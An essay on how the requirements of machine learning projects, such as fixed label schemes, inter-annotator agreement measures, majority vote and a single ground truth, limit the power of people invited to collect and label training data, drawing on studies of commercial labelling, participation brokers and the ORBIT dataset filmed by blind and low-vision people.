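# How the needs of machine learning projects limit participation in data collection and labelling

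## How training data are made and what participation means

In participatory data collection and labelling, the people whom an AI system will affect help make the examples used to train it. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers give a program, called a model, many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. In many projects each example carries a label, or annotation, that describes what it shows, such as "dent" for a photograph or "abusive" for a message. Chatbot developers use labels too. They have people compare or rate a model's answers and then train the model further on those judgements.

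The people who choose the examples and write the labels have some influence over what the finished system does. Researchers, charities and some companies have therefore started to invite stakeholders, meaning anyone who will use a system or be affected by it, to help make it. A stakeholder who does so is a participant. In data work, participating means supplying, choosing or labelling data, or setting the rules for doing so.

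People can take part in a project without deciding anything about it. Participants have decision power when they can settle a question about the project, not just give an opinion on it. The project also has instrumental needs, which are the things it must get from participants to build its model, whether or not they want to provide them. Most of these needs are set before the first participant joins.

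### One photograph, from collection to label

An ordinary commercial job shows where the needs of machine learning projects come from. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed one at a small labelling company in Sofia, Bulgaria, and describe it in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. A Spanish client had sent the company photographs of damaged cars. The company's founder believed the client wanted an app for reporting damage to insurers, but the man who coordinated the work did not know what the labels were for.

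Before it reached Sofia, somebody had decided what data to gather, from whom and in what form. That decision is the dataset specification. It covers format because a model works on numbers laid out the same way every time. An image model, for example, takes in a grid of pixels. The driver can add that the door no longer shuts properly only if the specification includes a field for that remark.

The worker then opened the photograph in software that the client had built for the purpose, chose the damaged part from a sidebar (such as door, tyre or bonnet), outlined the damage, and chose its type and severity. A fixed list of categories like this is called a label scheme, or taxonomy. The list is closed because a standard classifier has one output per category, and engineers set the number of outputs before training. Adding a category halfway through is possible but laborious. If "rust" is added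 in week three, somebody has to recheck every picture from weeks one and two, because a missing "rust" label there could mean either that the car had no rust or that nobody was looking for it.

Each category also needs enough examples. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 photographs show scratches and 100 show cracked lights. A model that always answers "scratch" is right 99% of the time but never identifies a cracked light. Engineers can collect more pictures of cracked lights, merge that category into a broader one or drop it. These choices matter much more when the categories are groups of people than when they are types of car damage. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on labelling, reports a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities while preparing the data, by dropping categories with few members.

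Labels also have to be consistent. The client had supplied annotation guidelines, the written rules for applying the label scheme, as a PDF with step-by-step instructions and sample pictures. Workers still disagreed about exactly where a scratch ended. When their outlines differed, the coordinator called them into the office and went through the task with them for a few hours. The founder called these sessions alignment meetings and thought them essential, which is reasonable from an engineering point of view. If similar scratches are labelled "minor" in one batch and "severe" in another, and nothing in the pictures accounts for the difference, the model has nothing from which to learn the distinction.

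At the end, the project stores one answer for the photograph and treats it as correct. Engineers use this answer, called the ground truth, both to train the model and to test it, so a model that reproduces a mistake in the labels will score well on a test that contains the same mistake.

Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having a model propose labels and a person check them. They note that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree with it. A participant in such a project starts with both the earlier model's guesses and the client's categories.

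### Measuring agreement

Projects usually check consistency by giving the same items to more than one annotator and computing inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often different people give the same item the same label. The raw percentage can mislead badly when the thing of interest is rare, so most measures correct for chance. The best known for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

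Perfect agreement scores 1, the agreement expected by chance scores 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Suppose two annotators listen to the same 100 audio clips and each marks 10 as containing a threat, but they never mark the same clip.

| | B marks the clip | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks the clip | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A does not | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

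If two annotators each mark ten of 100 clips as threats and have none in common, they still agree on the 80 clips that neither marked, so observed agreement is 0.80. Two people who each marked 10% of clips at random would, on average, both mark 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass over 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. If the two annotators had marked five of the same clips, observed agreement would have risen only to 0.90, but kappa would have risen to about 0.44.

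Kappa does not show why two annotators disagree. Annotator B may have been careless, or may have grown up with a dialect, as A did not, in which certain polite phrases are threats. Kappa would be the same in either case because it is calculated only from counts of their labels. A project that has promised a minimum kappa can reach it by improving the guidelines, deleting the category that causes disagreement or replacing B.

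Munir and colleagues object to all such measures, including Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which handle more than two annotators. They argue that the measures penalise variation that reflects real disagreement on subjective tasks. This seems right about how projects use the scores, but less clearly right about the scores themselves. A low kappa accurately shows that people labelled differently, but projects go wrong when they assume the differences must be errors.

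### What majority vote discards

Many projects combine several annotators' opinions into one ground truth by majority vote, keeping only the most common label. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Majority vote therefore works very well for correcting slips of attention.

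The argument assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which is false when they miss something for a shared reason. Ten annotators might read a message that indirectly insults a disabled person. Three recognise the insult because they have lived with such remarks, while the other seven, who have not, mark the message harmless. The project stores only the majority label, "harmless", so the file doesn't record the 7–3 split, who the three were or what they saw. A model that learns to label such messages harmless will then be scored as correct.

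Adding annotators makes this worse, because the majority vote of a larger sample more reliably matches the view of the larger group. If 30% of the available annotators would recognise the insult and the project draws three at random, a majority of them will recognise it about 22% of the time. With eleven annotators, this falls to about 8%.

Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago, in which student annotators marked fewer posts as aggressive than community members did. Munir and colleagues interpret the community's labels as protective, which leaves some room for argument about which group was right in any given case, but the choice of annotators plainly changed the data. They also cite work on "jury learning", a technique in which a practitioner chooses the mix of people whose judgement the model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14% of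 decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Most decisions on that task therefore stayed the same, but those that changed may well be the ones that matter most to the people affected.

Of all the needs in the pipeline, a single ground truth looks the most like a habit rather than a mathematical requirement. A project can record that 3 of 10 annotators chose a label and train a model to predict that share. It can also keep annotators' written reasons, or have them discuss hard cases before they label. Munir and colleagues favour all of these, and point to research on hate speech in conflict zones where disagreement reached 71% and only discussion among local experts could resolve it. However, discussion takes time, and more detailed records need people to interpret them. A platform must also still decide whether to remove a message or leave it up, although whoever decides will then know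 that annotators disagreed.

The review's central claim is that projects manufacture ground truth through a series of choices, most of them invisible to outsiders. It covers 346 papers, selected from 30,897 records from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three conferences on human-computer interaction, cooperative work and fairness supplied 256 of the papers, while NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, supplied 18 after a stricter filter. The review is good evidence of the ways in which labelling can erase minority judgements, but because its sample is uneven, it is much weaker evidence of how common each of them is across the industry.

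### Who settles the categories in commercial labelling

Most labelling is paid work for a client, and any participatory project should be judged against that baseline. Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks in 2019 at two labelling companies, one in Sofia and one in Buenos Aires. They conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers elsewhere and with engineers at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images. The Sofia company employed refugees and migrants from the Middle East, mostly as freelancers. The Buenos Aires company had about 200 workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, who earned the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour.

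In one project in Sofia, the client wanted photographs of people labelled for a facial recognition model. The workers received instructions by email to draw a box around each face and mark the person's sex (male or female), age band and ethnicity. The ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afro-American, with no separate category for people from the workers' own region. Yet the workers described the task as easy, and the coordinator could not remember any questions about it. The founder explained that if there had been a question, the company would have asked the client and done as the client said.

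A project in Buenos Aires is a more informative example because the client left the categories open. A large local corporation, which was testing several labelling companies before awarding a contract, wanted a count of the vehicles entering a petrol station, by type. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups and SUVs as they appeared, and wondered whether an ambulance was a category of its own. The workers formally had the power to decide the label scheme, but they disliked the ambiguity, and the quality analyst described the team as trying to guess what the client would value most. Because a contract was at stake, the client's expected preferences limited the workers' freedom to choose categories.

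Managers at every company in the study defined quality in roughly the same way, as doing what the client expects. Miceli and colleagues see this as an exercise of power that has come to look like a technical matter, and they think the usual concern with annotators' personal biases overlooks it. They do not claim that standardisation is harmful in itself, and the workers they interviewed preferred clear instructions and short lists when deadlines were tight. Two companies are also a small sample, and limited English kept some of the Sofia interviews shallow. But Munir and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere, in repeated reports of workers replacing their own reading of an item with the one they thought the requester wanted, because a deviant answer could cost them their pay. Where that happens, high agreement between annotators, as measured by kappa, may mostly reflect how well they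 guess the same client's wishes.

### Ways of grading participation

If the client makes the decisions in commercial labelling, a participatory project should be able to show which decisions it has transferred to participants. Several scales exist for this purpose, and the oldest in common use comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods on eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the result. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation, in which officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism. Residents may hear and be heard, and even sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents first gain real power at partnership, where they can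 negotiate. They have more under delegated power, where they hold most of the seats, and the most under citizen control.

Two of Arnstein's examples of consultation are directly relevant to data work. In the first, surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suspected that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if someone had mentioned free health insurance. An annotator choosing from a sidebar is in a similar position. In the second, planners in Denver had assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping, because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. So consultation can change a plan, but there is no assurance that it will. Arnstein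 also noted that hiring local people could happen on any of the eight rungs, and the same is true of paying a community to label data.

A ladder ranks projects mainly by power, while *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) classifies participation by purpose. The three purposes, which overlap in practice, are to improve an algorithm's performance, to improve a design process, and to let a community explore together what it needs. The paper places community labelling under the first. The organisers set the roles in advance, the tasks are small, and participants seldom see the larger system or can negotiate over it. Such work can still do good, for instance by getting a neglected group properly represented in a dataset. When the purpose is to improve a process, participants may change the product but cannot question whether it should exist. Only collective exploration lets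 them ask that, and Birhane and colleagues consider it rare in AI. One example they give is the Māori speakers who recorded and labelled their own language and kept control of the recordings.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) coded 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. Their framework has four modes of participation, from consulting stakeholders through including them and collaborating with them to letting them own the project. It applies these modes separately to four questions: why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form the participation takes. A project can thus invite a wide range of people but restrict what they may discuss.

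All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface. Eight let them shape the system's scope or purpose, and eight let them influence the model itself, such as the features it used or its threshold for making a decision. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that drew out people's preferences or values through interviews, surveys and similar methods, 57 did so only once. No project involved stakeholders early on in deciding how the participation should run. None let them rule out AI either, but as Delgado and colleagues point out, these were AI projects by definition, and a project that dropped AI at the participants' request would probably not have produced a paper for them to find. In a second survey, Corbett and others applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participatory AI and also found that most of it informed or consulted people, according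 to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025).

The 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed time, money and orders from superiors for limited participation. Many had turned to proxies. Some used human stand-ins: teachers played children, actors played patients, and technology companies asked employees who shared a background with the intended users. This is cheap and sometimes informative, but it assumes that one member of a group can represent the rest, and technology company employees may be atypical of almost any group. Other teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to vote on their behalf. One interviewee, whose project allocated resources, found that people's priorities had changed considerably by the end of the exercise because comparing cases had made them think about the needs of others. A model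 trained on their initial answers would have missed this change.

A third kind of go-between was a specialist in user research, who talked to the stakeholders while the engineers hardly met them. People in this position are participation brokers, who recruit participants, run the activities and turn what participants produce into inputs for a model. Brokers make many projects possible, and researchers have since interviewed them about their work. They also decide, often alone, whom to invite and which of the participants' comments to pass on to the engineers.

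### Reasons for inviting people, and participation-washing

These arrangements reflect two different reasons for wanting participation. The instrumental reason is that it leads to a better product, a fairer dataset or easier acceptance. The intrinsic reason, which Delgado and colleagues call normative, is that people should have a say in what affects them, whether or not this improves the product.

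Instrumental and intrinsic reasons for participation often support the same decisions. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers labelled specialised material 1.9 times as accurately as paid workers, which is a very strong instrumental reason to involve volunteers. They credit the volunteers' motivation in one place and their lived experience in another, and a project would need to know which explanation is right before it copied the method. The two kinds of reasons lead to different decisions when participants want something that the model does not need. A team with intrinsic reasons then has to consider changing the project, while a team with purely instrumental reasons will leave it as it is and may stop inviting people once its model is accurate enough.

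In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) identify three tensions between participatory methods and commercial AI. Companies tend to value public input instrumentally, while the participatory tradition values it for its own sake. Companies also centralise development, which participatory work spreads out, and they deal with publics they can calculate rather than publics that identify themselves. Young and colleagues do not think these tensions are inevitable. Commercial AI grew because people invested heavily in its infrastructure, and participation could grow in the same way if someone funded it. Elmqvist and colleagues are less hopeful about very large general-purpose models, because they think the capital required puts training out of reach of any community process. They see more room for participation in specialised systems built on top of these models, where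 local knowledge still shapes the data.

When a project uses participation as a means to its own ends but describes it as valuable in itself, critics call this participation-washing, because it presents people's labour or consultation as shared power when those people decided nothing important. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn against it in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, where they distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They argue that machine learning is already full of participants. ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that helped to launch modern image recognition, depended on hundreds of thousands of photographers and on crowdworkers who added the labels. Web users also contribute to machine learning whenever they pick out pictures to prove that they are human. Hardly any of these people had a say in the terms, and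 many did not know that they were contributing.

Sloane and colleagues call this participation to establish that developers owe it to these people to ask for their consent, let them opt out, and pay them. The word may still seem odd, since it could make the practice sound more dignified than it is. They say consultation has to fit its particular setting, and participation as justice requires a long partnership, which they doubt most companies can sustain.

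One practitioner who spoke to Delgado and colleagues admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but maintained that this was better than nothing. That is hard to dismiss when a project would otherwise have asked nobody, and the Denver planners did learn something from being contradicted. But Delgado and colleagues reject it as a general rule, because a token exercise can exhaust participants and replace a more serious one. Arnstein had similarly argued decades earlier that participation that redistributes no power lets those in charge claim they considered every side. Two hours of consultation about a dataset's labels may improve them, but it becomes participation-washing when the project then tells funders or the public that the community designed the system.

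## What facilitators of participatory projects report

Participation brokers deal with both the people a project invites and the engineers who use what those people produce, so they can see mismatches between the two. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 brokers for *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), asking whom each had brought in as a participant, at which stages those people took part, and what happened to their contributions.

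### The interviews

The two researchers, both at the Australian National University, first wrote to people who had published papers about participatory projects at a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning, part of a major conference. They asked these people to recommend others, and in the second round they gave priority to projects outside North America and Europe. Of the 34 people they contacted, 18 gave a one-hour video interview between November 2022 and mid-2023.

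Nine projects were in the United States, three in South Asia, two each in Africa and Europe, and one each in Latin America and Oceania. Ten interviewees worked in universities, five in civil society organisations, two in industry and one in government. Many of the people approached in industry and government were too busy or too worried about anonymity to take part. Only three projects mainly produced a dataset. Eight mainly produced a model, which usually involves collecting data too, and seven mainly produced some other kind of information.

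Cooper and Zafiroglu used reflexive thematic analysis. Cooper read every transcript and attached codes, which are short descriptions of what a passage is about. The two researchers revised the codes together over three rounds and then grouped them into themes. This is also a kind of labelling, but the list of codes stays open during the work, and the researchers' own judgement counts as part of the analysis. Because the method produces themes rather than counts, a finding that "several" brokers met a difficulty is good evidence that the difficulty arises and of how it arises, but not of how common it is.

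The sample favours admired projects, because the researchers looked for work that their field already recognised as collaborative. It was unlikely to include brokers who doubt the value of participation. The researchers also interviewed no participants, so the study reports participants' frustration only as brokers noticed it and chose to mention it. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of recruitment, includes interviews with five researchers but none with participants. Brokers probably describe their own projects favourably, so their accounts of problems are more convincing than their accounts of successes.

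### Whom brokers invite

The brokers had started most of the projects themselves. They then chose the participants, usually from among the intended users, such as doctors who would work with a diagnostic tool. In every setting they relied heavily on organisations and communities they already knew. Some did this partly to balance power, because an established organisation has its own leaders and can leave a project, while a group assembled by a broker exists only for that project. But this makes people who belong to no organisation even less likely to be heard.

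Brokers had more trouble involving indirect stakeholders, the people affected by a system they do not use, such as patients whose doctors use a diagnostic tool. Some indirect stakeholders did not care enough to take part, and some brokers doubted that these people needed to. One interviewee questioned whether someone who only consumes a product has to be included, and another insisted that "innovation is not a consensus-building process".

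A team that needed everybody's agreement might never finish a label scheme, but participation does not require consensus. A project can let participants vote, or give them a veto on one question and no say on the others. Somebody still has to decide when people disagree, but the remark about innovation is no reason for that to be the development team. The same interviewee also said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms, and hoped for more transparency in the meantime, so the remark may partly describe how the field works.

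### Open tasks and closed categories

Brokers involved participants most readily in collecting and labelling data. Most found model development, the stage at which engineers choose and train the model, the hardest to open up. It involves many technical choices, and brokers knew of few dependable tools to help non-specialists make them. Some also thought this stage mattered less. "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there," one said.

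If that is right, participants who label data work on the part of the project that most affects the result. Their influence still depends on who wrote the label scheme. People who sort messages into "threat" and "no threat" may supply nearly everything the model learns but have no say in whether those are the right categories.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that participants could affect the system through the data they gave and the labels they applied, but that brokers had the power to decide which categories existed and which were correct. This conclusion is plausible and resembles what Miceli and colleagues found in commercial labelling, where the client made the final decision. However, it is less well documented than the rest of the study. It appears in the paper's discussion with a reference to a general book on classification, and the paper quotes no broker describing how a particular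 set of categories came about.

The evidence is more direct on what happened in the sessions. Participants came with problems they wanted to solve, brokers had to turn what participants said into machine-readable data, and the conversation narrowed to the data formats that a classification model requires. Suppose a tenants' association joins a project to detect threatening messages from landlords. Its members want to talk about a landlord who turns off the heating but never threatens anybody in writing. The project needs a "yes" or "no" label for each message, so the data can't record the heating problem, and the broker has to bring the discussion back to the messages.

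Several brokers said that participants became frustrated at this point. One explained that facilitators learn particular ways of engaging communities, and that "sometimes the community just doesn't want to engage that way". Another said the difficulty was getting participants to express their concerns and needs "correctly". The tenants in the example expressed their concern clearly, and it is incorrect only because it doesn't fit the format.

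Some of this frustration comes from facilitators' training and their organisations' priorities rather than from the mathematics of machine learning. One interviewee said that many people who design labelling tasks don't feel they have the right training to run participatory activities, a skill that can take a very long time to develop. Several said that their organisations cared less about this skill than about processing data and building models. A more skilled facilitator might have used the heating story, for instance as a reason to collect repair requests as well as messages.

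Time and professional rewards also limited participation, and would do so even if a model could learn from any kind of data. One broker recalled data scientists who were frustrated because building relationships with participants left them less time for the technical questions they enjoyed. Brokers also found that publication venues wanted generalisable results, while their projects were tied to one place, and that machine learning work was rarely judged on the number or diversity of its participants.

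### What brokers did in response

Several brokers ran tutorials before data collection began. One argued that people who know how AI works can see why a project needs their data, and why in a particular form. Otherwise, this broker said, "the data is rubbish, and then you get a rubbish AI system". If all the photographs of damaged cars in a dataset were taken in bright sunlight, a model trained on them may fail on a car in a dark garage. A contributor who understands this will vary the lighting without being told.

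Other brokers set up feedback channels where participants could report whether the instructions were clear and whether the data reflected their own interests as well as the model's requirements. Feedback about participants' interests could in principle lead a project to change its dataset specification, but Cooper and Zafiroglu give no example of this.

Some brokers showed participants a working model at the start, because few people could imagine what machine learning might do for them until they had seen it work. This makes the discussion more concrete, but it also suggests that the answer will be a model. The paper cites a warning by Prabhakaran and Martin that using machine learning tools while a group is still defining its problem may rule out the choice not to use them. One interviewee had seen people rush to adopt technical solutions for problems that were not mainly technical.

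Participants had the most decision power near the end of projects, when they evaluated the model. Some brokers wanted to bring back the people who had collected the data to do this. Others, especially in fields such as health and law, preferred the intended users. For example, general physicians would test a tool even if specialists had labelled its data. In some projects in the Global South, local experts took control of testing and could decide whether a model improved on the existing system and was ready for use. This mattered most where the data scientists did not live in the community.

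The right to decide that a model is not ready is real power, and a team that has promised to respect it cannot treat the evaluation as a formality. However, this right is exercised late in the project. One broker said that models can be revised quickly in response to feedback. That is true of many faults, but a missing category is harder to fix because somebody has to go back over the data, and the project may have no money or time left for that.

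### Whether teaching gives participants power

Cooper and Zafiroglu propose that brokers become activists, meaning educators and advocates who maintain relationships with participants over time. A broker working with end users would teach them what machine learning can do and run exercises in which they imagine and contest possible systems. The broker would also learn from them about the place where the system will run, and argue for their interests with researchers and developers. A broker working with indirect stakeholders would treat their frustration, refusal and dissent as useful information about the system.

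The proposal builds on the teaching that some brokers already did, and their tutorials show its main weakness. The tutorials covered what the model needed, so a participant who has taken one can supply better data but has no more right to change what the project collects. Cooper and Zafiroglu recognise this problem and describe an "asymmetric division of learning", in which brokers decide what participants learn about machine learning while also learning from participants about their lives and work.

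Whoever introduces participants to AI also influences what they ask for. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, describe workshops in which members of the public designed imaginary AI agents out of Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. The team opened with a short introduction to AI to give everyone a common understanding. They later acknowledged that this introduction might have nudged participants, since a group from a computer science department had chosen what to present. *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (2022) reports the same risk, and adds that the introductory presentations and exercises took time away from participants' own designs.

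Leaving people untaught also influences what they ask for. The mothers Arnstein described asked for playgrounds partly because nobody had told them what else was possible. In *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), many of the social workers interviewed said that they and their colleagues needed to know more about data and AI before they could take part in design. One wanted training so that practitioners could help propose the direction of their technology. This is a request for influence, and refusing it because training might bias them would be patronising.

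For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They argue that meaningful participation has three steps, each of which depends on the one before: being informed, consenting, and having agency, which is the capacity to shape the outcome. One interviewee, whom they call Katie, had labelled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. She stopped after a job tagging photographs of border crossings made her realise that her labels might serve a purpose she disagreed with. She later became a campaigner for data workers' rights, and wished she had known more when she started labelling.

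Katie had not known what the labels were for, which is different from not knowing how to make good ones. Learning their purpose was useful to her because she could turn down the task. Another interviewee, Sabrina, moderated an online community as a volunteer and knew from her work as a researcher that companies were training language models on its content. Knowing this changed nothing, because she could withhold her work only by leaving a community she cared about. Kayla, an activist, supported AI literacy but worried that it might shift responsibility onto individuals. She pointed out that nobody has to be an expert on kitchen appliances, because regulators and companies are supposed to make them safe.

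To give participants power, teaching therefore has to cover the project's purpose and the alternatives to it. It also has to come while participants can still refuse or change something. In *Terms of Care*, for example, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) taught disability organisations about copyright before the organisations wrote licences for their own images. A tutorial on data requirements meets neither condition if it comes after the dataset has been specified. It may still be worth giving, because it keeps people from wasting effort on data that nobody can use, but it mainly trains them to meet the project's needs.

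### Whether a broker can be an advocate

The other half of the proposal is that brokers should take the participants' side, although the project usually employs the brokers. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed only three people from industry and government, so they can say little about how this would work in the organisations that deploy many of these systems.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) fills some of the gap for industry with a survey of 130 AI practitioners, most of them reached through a paid research platform, and ten interviews. Asked why their projects involved stakeholders, 58% of those surveyed chose understanding stakeholders' needs, while 11% chose giving agency to the people affected. The development team had a say in whom to involve in 44% of cases, and user researchers did in 9%. None of the ten interviewees had worked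 out a system's objectives together with its users or others it would affect.

Nearly all ten interviewees saw themselves as mediators who pressed for outside interests as far as their company's priorities allowed. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, which was concerned only about bad publicity. A mediator in such a company can argue for participants but cannot make anyone listen. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about stakeholder involvement and were probably more committed to it than most of their colleagues, so the usual situation is likely to be worse.

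In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied government agencies through documents instead of interviews with officials, on the grounds that interviews would reveal what practitioners believe about participation rather than what institutions did with it. The 22 documents cover three American cases: a tool that scores families for child welfare investigators in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's rules on surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record the input that fits their administrative categories, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and filter out demands not to deploy a system at all. They chose the cases to show different forms of this pattern, so the study cannot establish how widespread it is. But it raises a difficulty for brokers who want to turn frustration into feedback, because rewriting a demand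 to take a system down as a list of suggested improvements makes the complaint easier to process but removes the demand itself.

The social workers instead suggested training a small group of interested colleagues as champions to speak for them. These champions would presumably still answer to other social workers after the project ended, unlike a broker on the developer's payroll. But a few enthusiasts for technology may not represent colleagues who want nothing to do with it.

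In a later doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development*, which includes the broker interviews as one of four studies, Cooper (2025) argues that meaningful participation needs structural rather than technical changes. For projects with a particular community, Cooper still recommends that brokers become advocates, but now also calls for new forms of funding, evaluation and publication that would value work on relationships as highly as technical work. These would address the brokers' complaints about time and recognition quite directly. They would not by themselves give participants control of the categories, although a funder could make that a condition of a grant.

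The thesis treats large language models separately because most of their users have no broker. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the service's feedback features at the time, chiefly thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a comment box. They found that the design encouraged quick, individual remarks about performance and discouraged users from discussing an answer or giving feedback as a group. For systems of this size, Cooper recommends giving up the search for consensus and supporting groups that form around a shared concern, so that they can challenge where and why companies deploy a model as well as what it writes. The interviewee who said that innovation was not consensus-building was questioning how far to involve people beyond a system's users. Cooper also rejects consensus as the aim, but wants to give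 people who disagree more power to object.

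## Blind and low-vision people filming their own belongings

An ordinary object-recognition app can tell a blind person that there are keys on the table, but not whose keys they are. A teachable object recogniser is meant to identify the user's own things. The user films and names a few of them, and the app learns to pick them out. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for training such apps, made up of videos that blind and low-vision people filmed on their own iPhones and iPads in 2020 and early 2021. Researchers at Microsoft and three British universities built it with Microsoft funding. The participants, whom the researchers called collectors, wrote every object's name themselves. Few labelling projects could allow this, but ORBIT could because its models have the unusual task of learning each user's objects from that user's own videos and names.

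### A recogniser that each user teaches

Most recognition systems need hundreds or thousands of pictures per category, which is too many to expect people to take of their own keys. Few-shot learning trains a model so that it can later learn a new object from a handful of examples. Engineers first train the model on many people's belongings. In most of the methods that Massiceti and colleagues tried, the training procedure repeatedly adapts the model to some of one person's videos, tests it on that person's other videos, and adjusts it to adapt better next time. Later, a new user films their own things and the app adapts the model to them. When the user points the phone at a room, the model gives an answer for every frame of the video.

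The model chooses only from the user's own list. For a user with seven objects:

predicted object = whichever of the seven scores highest for this frame

A random guess would be right one time in seven. The main measure is frame accuracy, the share of a video's frames for which the model picks the right object, averaged over all the test videos.

A label only has to distinguish an object from the same person's other belongings. Participants could therefore type whatever names they liked without harming the model. One person's "my cup" didn't have to match another's "coffee mug", so the project needed no shared label scheme or agreement between annotators.

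The same task gave the researchers strong reasons to control the filming. They needed "clean" videos, which show an object alone on a clear surface, because users would register objects that way. They also needed "clutter" videos, which show the object among other things, to test whether the model could find it in a real room. An object without clutter videos couldn't be used in the main test, even if its owner had filmed it well. The clean videos also had to show different surfaces, since a model trained only on videos of a mug on one kitchen counter may learn to recognise the counter instead of the mug.

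The best of the four methods identified the right object in about 54% of clutter frames. A perfect model would have scored about 95%, because the object was sometimes out of view. With one method, accuracy for some individuals was as low as 25%. So in 2021 the project could not give participants a dependable app in return for their videos.

### What "disability-first" meant

*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti et al., 2021) describes how the team collected the data. The paper uses "disability-first" to mean an approach that serves a disabled community first and may then lead to innovation that benefits everyone. It contrasts this with the usual practice of building a dataset for the general public and adapting it for disabled people later.

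The principle had a practical basis. Blind people's pictures are more often blurred or badly framed, and researchers had tended to treat such pictures as outliers. Massiceti and colleagues' models were 6 to 28 percentage points less accurate on ORBIT's clean videos when trained on a large existing collection of sighted people's images than when trained on ORBIT. The project needed footage that only blind and low-vision people could supply, so there were both instrumental and intrinsic reasons to invite them.

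Theodorou and colleagues describe balancing the data that machine learning requires against the demands on collectors. Although the project was disability-first, the researchers decided where that balance lay. Some of their decisions helped both the collectors and the model. They asked for video instead of photographs because a moving camera is more likely to catch the object at some point, which spares the person repeated attempts and gives the model more images. They also accepted blurred or lopsided footage if the object was visible at some point in the video, though they asked people to redo some videos shot in near darkness.

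The team's app guided filming with spoken prompts, ticking sounds and vibrations, which made the project accessible to some blind people. But the team built it for Apple devices, so participants needed an expensive phone, as well as plenty of storage and a stable internet connection. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements could further marginalise people who could not meet them.

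### How the filming rules changed

Before the main collection, the researchers visited eight blind and low-vision people at home for 90 minutes each. Each participant filmed five objects. For the clean videos, they used two techniques: starting close and drawing the phone back, and showing the object's different sides. Both kept the object in view, so the researchers combined them. Participants also devised their own techniques. Some kept their hands out of the picture by putting a small object down and turning it only when necessary, and the researchers adopted this method. In the test videos, some swept the camera across the scene until it reached the object. The researchers worried that a model might learn that objects always appear in the last few seconds, so they standardised this panning movement and asked for one such video per object.

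The pilot participants had no trouble thinking of objects, so in the first phase the team asked each person to film ten. Only two people submitted ten complete sets of videos, 17 submitted no complete set, and participants said they could not remember the long instructions. The researchers then cut the requirements.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Objects requested | 10, including 2 large or immovable | 5 of any size |
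| Clean videos per object | 6 | 5 |
| Clutter videos per object | 1 drawing back, 1 panning | 2 drawing back |
| Videos requested in total | 80 | 35 |
| Contributors | 48 (target 100) | 52 (target 125) |
| Reward | £50 voucher | £25 to a charity; later £25 to the participant |

The researchers decided what to cut by training a model on reduced versions of the data from the first phase. Limiting each person to five objects in training lowered accuracy from 46.32% to 41.18%, which they were willing to accept. Accuracy rose from 36.21% with one clean video per object to 46.61% with four, but did not improve further with six (46.32%). This is a good way to test whether an instrumental need is real, and more projects could use it. Participants had prompted the changes by struggling, complaining and dropping out, but did not help choose them.

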